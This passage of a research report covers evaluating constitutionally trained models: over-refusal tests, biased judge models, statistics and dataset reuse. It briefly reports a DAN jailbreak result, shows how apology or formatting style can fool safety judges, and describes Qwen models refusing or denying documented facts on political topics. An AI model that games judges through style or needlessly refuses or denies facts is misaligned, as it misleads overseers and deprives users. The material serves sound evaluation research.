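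The virtuous and generic models did about equally well on ordinary harmful requests, though. A test with only such requests would not have shown the difference, so the test set should include questions where the constitution and generic safety data disagree.

A version of this control that takes less compute replaces every revision with a fixed refusal. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained on fixed refusals refused 76.0% of unsafe prompts and only 9.2% of safe prompts that looked unsafe. If a constitutional model does no better than a fixed-refusal model trained from the same base model, its critiques and revisions have not improved its decisions about when to refuse.

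Testing a model with the constitution in its prompt helps find the cause of a failure. When Dhoot and colleagues prompted four models with their risk-averse constitutions, all four followed them about equally well. After training, the two Gemma models nearly matched their prompted versions, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The Qwen models could evidently follow the constitution, so the weakness was in the training. All four trained models also became more inclined to favor immediate rewards, which is a good reason to test some behaviors that the constitution doesn't target.

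### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A replication must measure over-refusal as well as the attack success rate. The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

A harm classifier can't measure over-refusal, because a needless refusal is harmless text. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that the widely used classifier Llama Guard 3 usually detected less over-refusal in fine-tuned models than a search for typical refusal phrases did. But phrase searches miss subtle refusals, and constitutional models often decline by explaining an objection and suggesting something else. A safer method is to have a judge model label each answer, with an instruction that a polite explanation can still be a refusal.

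XSTest is also becoming too easy. *ORFuzz* (2025) notes that fixed tests like it often fail to trigger refusals in newer models. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test with about 1,100 prompts. On average, models refused 40% of its prompts, compared with 12% of XSTest's. Part of the gap arises because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had refused, and human annotators then selected those that seem sensitive but have a safe answer given enough context. Some refusals of such prompts are defensible, so the 40% overstates how often these models refuse everyday requests.

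Zhang and colleagues also sort answers into direct refusals, safe partial answers and full answers. Their "useful safety rate" counts a partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that gave only partial answers would score perfectly on both. Publishing the share of each type avoids this problem.

Refusal rates on safe and unsafe prompts are best reported together. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 rarely refused safe prompts but also complied with more of the unsafe ones.

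A replication needs separate tests of helpfulness, a check for test questions in the training data, and a count of answers that end in a loop. At least one helpfulness test should work without a judge model. IFEval, for example, has 541 prompts with instructions that a script can check, such as using no commas.

### Judges that reward style

Judge models can mistake a cautious tone for a safe answer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judges two versions of answers to safety-related prompts, identical except that one began with an apology, and asked which was safer. The correct verdict was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. When GPT-4 Turbo compared answers from two different models, adding the apology to one model's answers changed that model's win rate by 15 percentage points. Another judge, Command R, marked apologies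 down.

This bias is a particular problem for constitutional data. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, every example revision of an answer about stealing a wallet begins with "I apologize, but I cannot". A student model that learned to apologize but still gave the instructions could look much safer than it is.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of answers could raise a safety judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose two models with different styles each answer 40 of 100 requests harmfully. If the judge misses 10% of the first model's harmful answers and 34% of the second's, their measured attack success rates are 36% and 26%. The second model looks ten points safer because of its style, and testing more requests would make this false difference look more certain.

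Judges also do worse on some kinds of harm than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If a constitution has principles about financial or medical advice, people should check the judge's verdicts on them by hand.

Helpfulness judges can favor answers for their formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings or other markdown formatting. On a bias scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always chose markdown), four judges scored from 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators.

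Length bias depended on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models favored padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored short ones. Correcting for length therefore requires measuring the bias of the judge being used.

Soumik reports that position bias, a preference for the answer shown first or second, is now negligible. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because each test pair contained two identical answers. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, GPT-4o had no position bias on nearly identical answers, but when the answers came from different models, changing their order shifted win rates by 15 points. Running every comparison in both orders is still worthwhile.

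A judge can also favor a student trained on its own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, then used the three large models as judges. The leakage score measures how much more each judge in a pair favors its own student than the other judge does. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own judge and 40% under the other, the score is 20%.

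For GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen 2.5 14B. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, but those judges may still have been biased, because the score would also be zero if both favored the same student. The smallest students showed the most leakage, which is a problem for replications because most use small models.

Splitting a judgment into yes-or-no questions, instead of asking which answer is better, reduces this kind of favoritism but does not remove it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference could shift scores on a medical benchmark by up to 10 points. The bias was stronger for questions about whether an answer does something bad, and a constitution's prohibitions become questions of this kind. A majority vote of judges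 from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

A sensible minimum is two judge models from different families, neither of which wrote or rated the training data, plus blind human labels for a sample of the answers. Judging the answers again with apologies and formatting removed would show how much the result depends on style.

### How many prompts are enough

In Hugging Face's safety test, the constitutional models avoided harm on all ten requests. The usual formula for error bars gives a margin of zero for a perfect score, which is clearly wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The exact method gives a slightly wide interval and is easy to do by hand. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ gets ten out of ten with probability $p^{10}$. This equals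 2.5% when $p$ = 0.69, so the 95% interval runs from 69% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues prefer, starts at about 72%.

The baseline avoided harm on five of the ten requests. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two results as separate samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03 for 10/10 against 5/10. A difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the models were equally safe. Under the DAN jailbreak, the scores were 5/10 and 1/10, which is weak evidence of a difference (p ≈ 0.14).

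Both models received the same ten requests, though, so a paired test fits better. Without the jailbreak, the models differed on five requests, always in the constitutional model's favor. Five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, so the paired p-value is 0.06. The result is still suggestive, but not significant at the usual 5% level.

A rough formula gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at that threshold:

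$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{q - d^2}{d^2}$$

- $n$ is the number of prompts, each given to both models.
- $d$ is the true difference between the two models' rates.
- $q$ is the share of prompts on which one model answers harmfully and the other does not.

For a ten-point difference, $d$ is 0.1. If the models differ on 20% of prompts, $q$ is 0.2 and the test needs about 150 prompts. If their rates are 50% and 40% and their results are unrelated, $q$ is 0.5 and the test needs about 385 prompts. Detecting a five-point difference with $q$ at 0.2 takes about 620 prompts.

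Sampling many answers to the same prompt is a poor substitute for using more prompts. One safety test in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* collected 2,400 answers from each model, from only ten scenarios. The virtuous version of Mistral Large authorized the harmful act 63.3% of the time and the subordinate version 82.9%. The researchers correctly compared the ten scenario averages, which gave a p-value of 0.003. Treating all 2,400 answers as independent would have made the result look far more certain.

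Small subcategories and repeated tests also make differences between models hard to interpret. On 65 requests about illegal activities, the virtuous version complied once and the subordinate version seven times, but the p-value is 0.06. The paper also compares three models on 13 categories of power-seeking and related statements, without correcting for the number of tests. With 39 comparisons, about two would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the models were identical.

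None of these calculations cover variation between training runs, which only a second run with a different seed can reveal.

### What others need to repeat the work

| What to release | What it lets others do |
|---|---|
| The constitution, with its version | See which rules produced the data |
| The requests, and which stage used each one | Check for overlap with test questions |
| All prompts, including few-shot examples | Separate the effect of the principles from that of the examples |
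| Exact model versions | Use the same models |
| Sampling settings | Generate answers of similar variety and length |
| Raw and filtered outputs | Try a different filter |
| Judge prompts and individual verdicts | Rescore the answers with another judge |
| Training code, settings and seeds | Repeat the training |

Sampling settings are easy to forget. Brazilek and Tidmarsh disclose that they ran Grok-4-Fast without setting a temperature, which controls how random the output is, and that the default temperature is unknown. The length limit can matter even more. The agent tests in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* count an answer as taking no action if it reaches the limit before the model acts. Models trained on a constitution wrote longer answers, so a low limit would have made them look more passive than they were. The tests allowed up to 16,384 tokens.

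A release should also describe its training data along with its training details. The card for *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI* lists the learning rate, batch sizes and seed (42), and names the two datasets. But its "Training and evaluation data" section contains only the placeholder "More information needed", so a reader can't tell how much of each dataset was used.

Fixing the seed does not guarantee identical output, especially from a model accessed through a company's API. Even at temperature zero, 3.1% to 5.7% of verdicts from three of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judge models changed between runs. The individual verdicts are therefore worth saving, as Soumik did.

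Bevan released the code along with the generated SFT data and preference pairs, while *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* provides scripts to regenerate its data rather than the data itself. For the Qwen version, generating the data, training nine adapters and testing them took roughly 80 to 100 GPU-hours, which many research groups can afford.

Scripts make it easy to change the constitution and run everything again, but they don't let anyone inspect the data behind the published result. With scripts alone, nobody could have corrected the false scores in the original UltraFeedback. Some of the agent tests for the Qwen models also depend on Claude Sonnet 5 to play the user and Claude Opus 4.7 to judge, both closed models that Anthropic may retire.

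The best release has both the scripts and the data. Raw outputs from critique and revision include the harmful first answers, so a team might reasonably restrict access to those and publish the rest.

### Licences on model-written text

HH-RLHF has an MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. If a team takes requests from the dataset, has a closed model write the revisions, and publishes the result under the same licence, it can give permission only for rights it holds. It cannot waive the terms it accepted from the closed model's provider, which may forbid using the output to build competing models. Reuters reported in November 2026 that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict this. It is less clear how such terms affect someone who only downloads the dataset and never agreed to them.

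Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe this as a legal risk for companies that train on datasets such as UltraFeedback. Their own preference dataset, built at NVIDIA, avoids it at each step:

- More than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, but the team kept only what the users wrote and deleted ChatGPT's replies.
- In longer conversations, an NVIDIA model trained on openly licensed data wrote new replies to fill the gaps.
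- NVIDIA's own models wrote about 86% of the answers to be rated. Mixtral wrote 8%, and people wrote the remaining 6%.
- People rated the answers, with at least three annotators for each one.

The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each, under a licence that allows commercial use with attribution. The team discarded about half of all the ratings during quality control. A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on the result scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for the next-best model trained on permissively licensed data. ArmoRM, which has only 8 billion parameters but was trained partly on GPT-4's output, scored 90.8%, so avoiding closed models probably still lowered scores in 2024.

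HelpSteer2 uses human ratings rather than a constitution, but a constitutional pipeline can take the same approach by choosing open-weight models with suitable licences to write and judge the text. The licences of the starting model and the other training data matter too. The code for *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but two of its three model lines are for research only. The Mistral 7B line was trained on Alpaca, which has a non-commercial licence, and Mistral Large has a research licence. The Qwen line, in which the base model wrote its own revisions, has neither restriction.

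## How the released data shaped open-weight models

In 2023 and 2024, several teams trained open-weight models directly on UltraFeedback's answers and GPT-4's ratings of them. Later teams mostly kept parts of its method but generated new answers and ratings. Model cards and technical reports are better evidence of the dataset's influence than citation counts, which combine both kinds of use with papers that mention it only as background.

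### Zephyr and Tülu 2

Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B-beta in October 2023. Tunstall and colleagues built it by training Mistral 7B on UltraChat conversations with SFT, then on UltraFeedback pairs with DPO. They drew each rejected answer at random instead of taking the worst one, which made the comparisons harder and more varied.

They also trained versions that left out or replaced a stage.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
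|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one pass of DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

SFT accounts for most of Zephyr's chat ability, and DPO barely worked without it. Training the model to imitate UltraFeedback's best answers made it worse, while DPO on the same dataset raised its MT-Bench score. The comparisons were therefore more useful than the good answers. DPO's gain on AlpacaEval was smaller than the standard error of about 1.2 points, but the released model, which was trained for three passes through the pairs, reached 90.6%.

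In November 2023, the Allen Institute applied the recipe to a model ten times as large, Tülu 2 70B. The institute used its own mix of human and synthetic data for SFT and UltraFeedback for DPO. One of the developers wrote in Interconnects that the team copied Zephyr's DPO settings and that its first run succeeded. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 5 points in the first pass through the preference pairs, 4 in the second and very little in the third.

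The table shows what these and later models took from UltraFeedback.

| Model | Date | What it used | Kind of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | October 2023 | Answers and ratings | Dataset |
| Tülu 2 70B | November 2023 | Answers and ratings | Dataset |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | February 2024 | A cleaned version of the pairs | Dataset |
| SmolLM2 | November 2024 | Answers and ratings | Dataset |
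| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | The pipeline, with newer models | Method |
| Apertus | September 2025 | Instructions for writing truthful, helpful or honest answers | Method |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Judge-rated pairs, as one part of the mix | Method |
| Thomson | August 2026 | A pool of writers and a judge, inspired by Tülu 3 | Method, indirectly |
| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | The four rating aspects, in updated form | Method |

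### Why ratings spread further than revisions

Hugging Face's critique-and-revision dataset never became standard training data in the same way. Nobody has tested why, so any explanation is an inference.

Timing probably helped UltraFeedback. When Hugging Face released its constitutional dataset in February 2024, developers already had a working DPO recipe from Zephyr. The popular benchmarks also favored general helpfulness. A team could expect UltraFeedback to raise its AlpacaEval score, but AlpacaEval and MT-Bench hardly measure the safety gain from adding revised answers to harmful requests.

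Rated answers are also more flexible than revision pairs, whose labels are already fixed. With four rated answers per request, a developer can train a reward model, build pairs in several ways or reweight the aspects.

The values in a dataset may be the main limit on its reuse. Nearly every developer wants clear and accurate answers, but revised responses follow one particular constitution. A team with different principles has to generate new revisions, so it is more likely to copy the procedure than the dataset.

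### What the models inherited

Models trained on UltraFeedback may have picked up three tendencies from it. The evidence for each is partly measured and partly inferred.

| Tendency | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness over safety | The dataset has no harmlessness rating, and training on it left Tülu 2 13B's safety score almost unchanged | Models need other data to become safer |
| GPT-4's taste | Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose during DPO on GPT-4's ratings | Part of the rise reflects GPT-4's preferences, not users' |
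| English | Zephyr and Tülu 2 both got much worse at TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, after DPO | The mostly English pairs caused the drop |

The explanation for the drop on TyDi QA is plausible but uncertain, because the test compares short answers with a reference text, and a model that learns to write longer answers can lose points in any language. Running DPO on translated pairs would help separate the two possible causes.

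Zephyr also produced unusually toxic output on ToxiGen, a test of whether models produce hateful text. Interconnects suggests that the SFT data was the cause. Hugging Face had filtered UltraChat to remove conversations in which the assistant says that it has no emotions or opinions, and this probably removed some refusals too. UltraFeedback's lack of a harmlessness rating is another possible cause, but Tülu 2 used the same preference data and nearly the same DPO settings without producing unusually toxic output. The two models have different base models, however, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

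### Apertus and the Swiss AI Charter

Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The first two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, came out in September 2025. *Apertus v1 Technical Report* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers used a constitution for some of the preference training.

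The Swiss AI Charter is a little over two pages long and has 11 articles, each with several numbered clauses. Its subjects include response quality, human agency, preventing harm and resolving value conflicts. One clause requires the AI to leave ultimate control with humans, and another forbids it to seek power or try to preserve itself.

The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about whether chatbots should follow each article. It reports average agreement of 97.3%, although the rates listed for the 11 articles average 96.4%. Both figures exclude "neutral" and "unsure" answers. About 91% of all responses, including those, were favorable.

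Such high agreement is unsurprising for principles like using verified facts. The respondents judged a finished list one article at a time, so their answers are little help in deciding what a model should do when two articles conflict. Participants in Anthropic's experiment with public input had more influence because they wrote the statements and voted on them.

The charter applied only to controversial prompts, those whose answers depend on a person's values. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, classified 72,698 prompts as controversial, about 16% of the total. A general reward model scored answers to the other 380,537. The classifications matched human labels only 73% of the time, but people also often disagreed about which prompts were controversial.

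For a controversial prompt, the pipeline gave Qwen3-32B the full charter, the question and one answer, and the model rated the answer from 1 to 9 without an explanation. The pipeline averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability, as Melikidze and colleagues later did for UltraFeedback, so an answer about whether Switzerland should join the European Union could score 7.4. Qwen then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them more precisely.

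Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained on these results with quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO). DPO uses only the fact that one answer is better than another. QRPO uses each answer's rank among ten answers that Apertus itself gave before this training:

$$R_q(x,y) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\{R(x,y_j)\le R(x,y)\}$$

- $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer in training.
- $y_1,\dots,y_{10}$ are Apertus's own ten answers.
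- $R$ is the judge's score.
- $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise.

If eight of the ten score 7.4 or less, the example answer gets a reward of 0.8. This reward would stay the same if the judge rated every answer to a difficult question one point too low. In the team's tests, QRPO and DPO did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the larger one.

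The researchers checked the judge by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer progressively worse, then testing whether its scores reflected the decline. This shows that Qwen can detect damage it caused, but it is weaker evidence that Qwen applies the charter as Swiss residents would. Neither this check nor the survey measures whether training on the scores changed Apertus's answers.

### Apertus 1.5: feedback instead of scores

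The second version, from October 2026, separates general quality from the charter. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, kept the prompts from Olmo 3's preference dataset but discarded its answers and labels. To build a new static dataset, they had 24 models write answers and a large Qwen model rate them using the updated UltraFeedback rubrics. For each prompt, the highest-rated answer became the chosen one and the lowest-rated became the rejected one.

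The team also used online DPO, in which Apertus writes new answers throughout training and a judge picks the best and worst. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model, DPO on the static pairs left the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, at about 80%, while online DPO raised it to 86.1%. This difference suggests why developers now reuse prompts more than answers. But online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle, so the team trained that model on the static pairs first.

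The charter stage came last and used a method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO):

1. Apertus answers a request.
2. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the answer and the charter and writes feedback on how to follow the charter more closely.
3. Apertus receives the request again with the feedback added, and computes how likely each token of its original answer now is.
4. Training moves Apertus towards these new probabilities when it sees only the request.

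SDPO keeps the critique from the 2022 pipeline but never writes out a revision, so the model trains on answers it actually gives, without phrases left over from rewriting. For example, if the feedback is that an answer about a medical symptom sounds too certain, the overconfident words should become less likely.

Xu and colleagues compared four sources of requests for this stage: Olmo 3's preference prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, the PRISM dataset of conversations about values, and safety prompts from the company Gretel. Gretel's prompts produced the best alignment with the charter, and using more than 8,354 of them had no measurable benefit. The team again discarded the answers that came with the dataset.

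The team also let Apertus criticise itself in place of Qwen. Self-criticism aligned the model better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%, but lowered its mathematics performance by about 3%, so the team chose Qwen. The result is further evidence that a model with 8 billion parameters can now write useful critiques.

Only the 8-billion-parameter release includes the charter stage. In early tests, SDPO made the larger model worse, especially at mathematics, so the team dropped it. After the release, they traced the problem to different tokenizer settings in the DPO and SDPO runs. With the settings corrected, SDPO improved the larger model's charter alignment by 2.4% and its coding by 1.1%, and lowered its chat score by 1.2%.

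That gain is small compared with the 21.3 points that general preference training had already added to the larger model's charter alignment. During online DPO, the judge scored only helpfulness. Under several articles of the charter, answers should be clear, accurate and useful, so a better chat model will follow those articles more closely regardless of its values. A test limited to questions where the charter conflicts with ordinary helpfulness would show more clearly what SDPO adds.

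Outsiders can run such a test because the team released versions of the 8-billion-parameter model from before and after the charter stage. It also published the rated answers and the preference pairs.

### Thomson and Snowdon

In August 2026, the information company Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London instead changed the values of models that another company had already trained. Chen, Parker and colleagues (*Thomson*, 2026) started with two Qwen models of 35 and 397 billion parameters. They first changed the models' values to make versions called Snowdon, then trained these further for legal, tax and journalistic work to produce Thomson.

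The standard was the Public AI Constitution, which draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The main target was Qwen's behavior on politically sensitive subjects. According to the Snowdon model card hosted by FriendliAI, this behavior ranged from refusing to answer to denying documented facts, and the researchers used 866 China-related topics to find its source in the model.

To realign Qwen, the researchers first found patterns in its internal activations linked to the unwanted behavior and adjusted the weights to weaken those patterns, Silverman explains in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*. They then used DPO on pairs built from the constitution.

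Experts wrote some of the chosen answers. For example, if a model answered a question about a disputed border with only one government's position, an expert would add the competing claims, check the result against the constitution and save it as the chosen answer, with the original as the rejected one. For the synthetic pairs, three open models rewrote Qwen's answers using the constitution, and a judge discarded refusals and revisions that were outdated or evasive.

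This is similar to Hugging Face's shortcut of treating every revision as the chosen answer, except that the judge first removes some of the bad revisions. Chen and colleagues also added a loss term that keeps the probability of the chosen answers high.

Together, the weight edit and DPO raised the models' scores by roughly 75 points out of 100 on the lab's own test of balance on contested political topics. General ability changed by no more than a point. Chen and colleagues give no separate figure for the preference data. According to the model card, the weight edit produced most of the change and DPO corrected what remained, so the preference data probably contributed the smaller part. Running DPO on an unedited Qwen model would measure the data's effect on its own.

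The sources also differ on where the rejected answers came from. The technical report says the synthetic pairs used answers from the original Qwen model, while the model card says all rejected answers came from an early edited version. If they came from the original model, much of the DPO training may have discouraged evasions that the edit had already made rare.

A wider set of tests shows a possible cost. Higher scores are better in every column.

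| Model | Political neutrality | Robustness | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 51.5 | 66.7 | 95.9 |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large | 85.3 | 42.2 | 78.8 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 97.3 | 60.3 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.5 | 48.7 | 89.2 |
| Snowdon-1.1-Small | 91.5 | 47.3 | 87.7 |
| Thomson-1.0-Small | 98.5 | 56.3 | 89.1 |

The report emphasizes that realignment lowered refusals of unsafe requests by only 0.8 percentage points. But the large Snowdon model lost 17 points in adversarial testing and more than 24 in robustness. Models wrote out their reasoning in these tests but not in the refusal test, which may explain some of the difference. Later training recovered most of the losses.

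That training also raised political neutrality. According to the *Thomson-1.0-Small* model card, Thomson Reuters used the constitution again as a reward during reinforcement learning. Much else changed between Snowdon and Thomson, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

These results are relevant to Apertus too, because Qwen models judged its answers. *Living constitutions* argues that countries without their own AI constitution will end up with the norms of the leading developers. Apertus has its own charter, but a Qwen judge that avoids certain political subjects might reward answers that also avoid them. This is only an inference, since Apertus used different Qwen versions from those Thomson Reuters realigned. Rescoring the controversial answers with a judge from another model family would test it.

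Thomson Reuters released the weights of the small Thomson model, and *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on open search systems, also describes the model as publicly available. The weights of *Snowdon1.0-Large*, the large model from the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab, are also public under the Apache 2.0 licence, but its model card is empty. Its page showed 33 downloads in a month, compared with 2,286 for the small Thomson model.

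The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* page lists the constitution, models and three test datasets as released, but no preference pairs and no model with only the weight edit. Outsiders therefore can't inspect the expert revisions or separate their effect from the effect of the weight edit.

### Where UltraFeedback is still in use

Neither Apertus 1.5 nor Thomson reports training on UltraFeedback's original ratings. The dataset's answers come from models of 2023 or earlier, and current teams can generate better ones cheaply. Most open-weight developers don't publish their preference data, though, so some may still use the original ratings. Download counts can't show whether they do, because a download for a student's experiment counts the same as one for training a major model.

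Researchers still train on UltraFeedback. In October 2026, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* combined it with HH-RLHF and four other public datasets to study how training on one value affects a model. The researchers labeled the pairs by the values they involve and built a separate set of 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values from a constitution. They dropped the constitution's other values because the six datasets had too few relevant pairs. A developer who wants to train a model on the omitted values would have to create new data.
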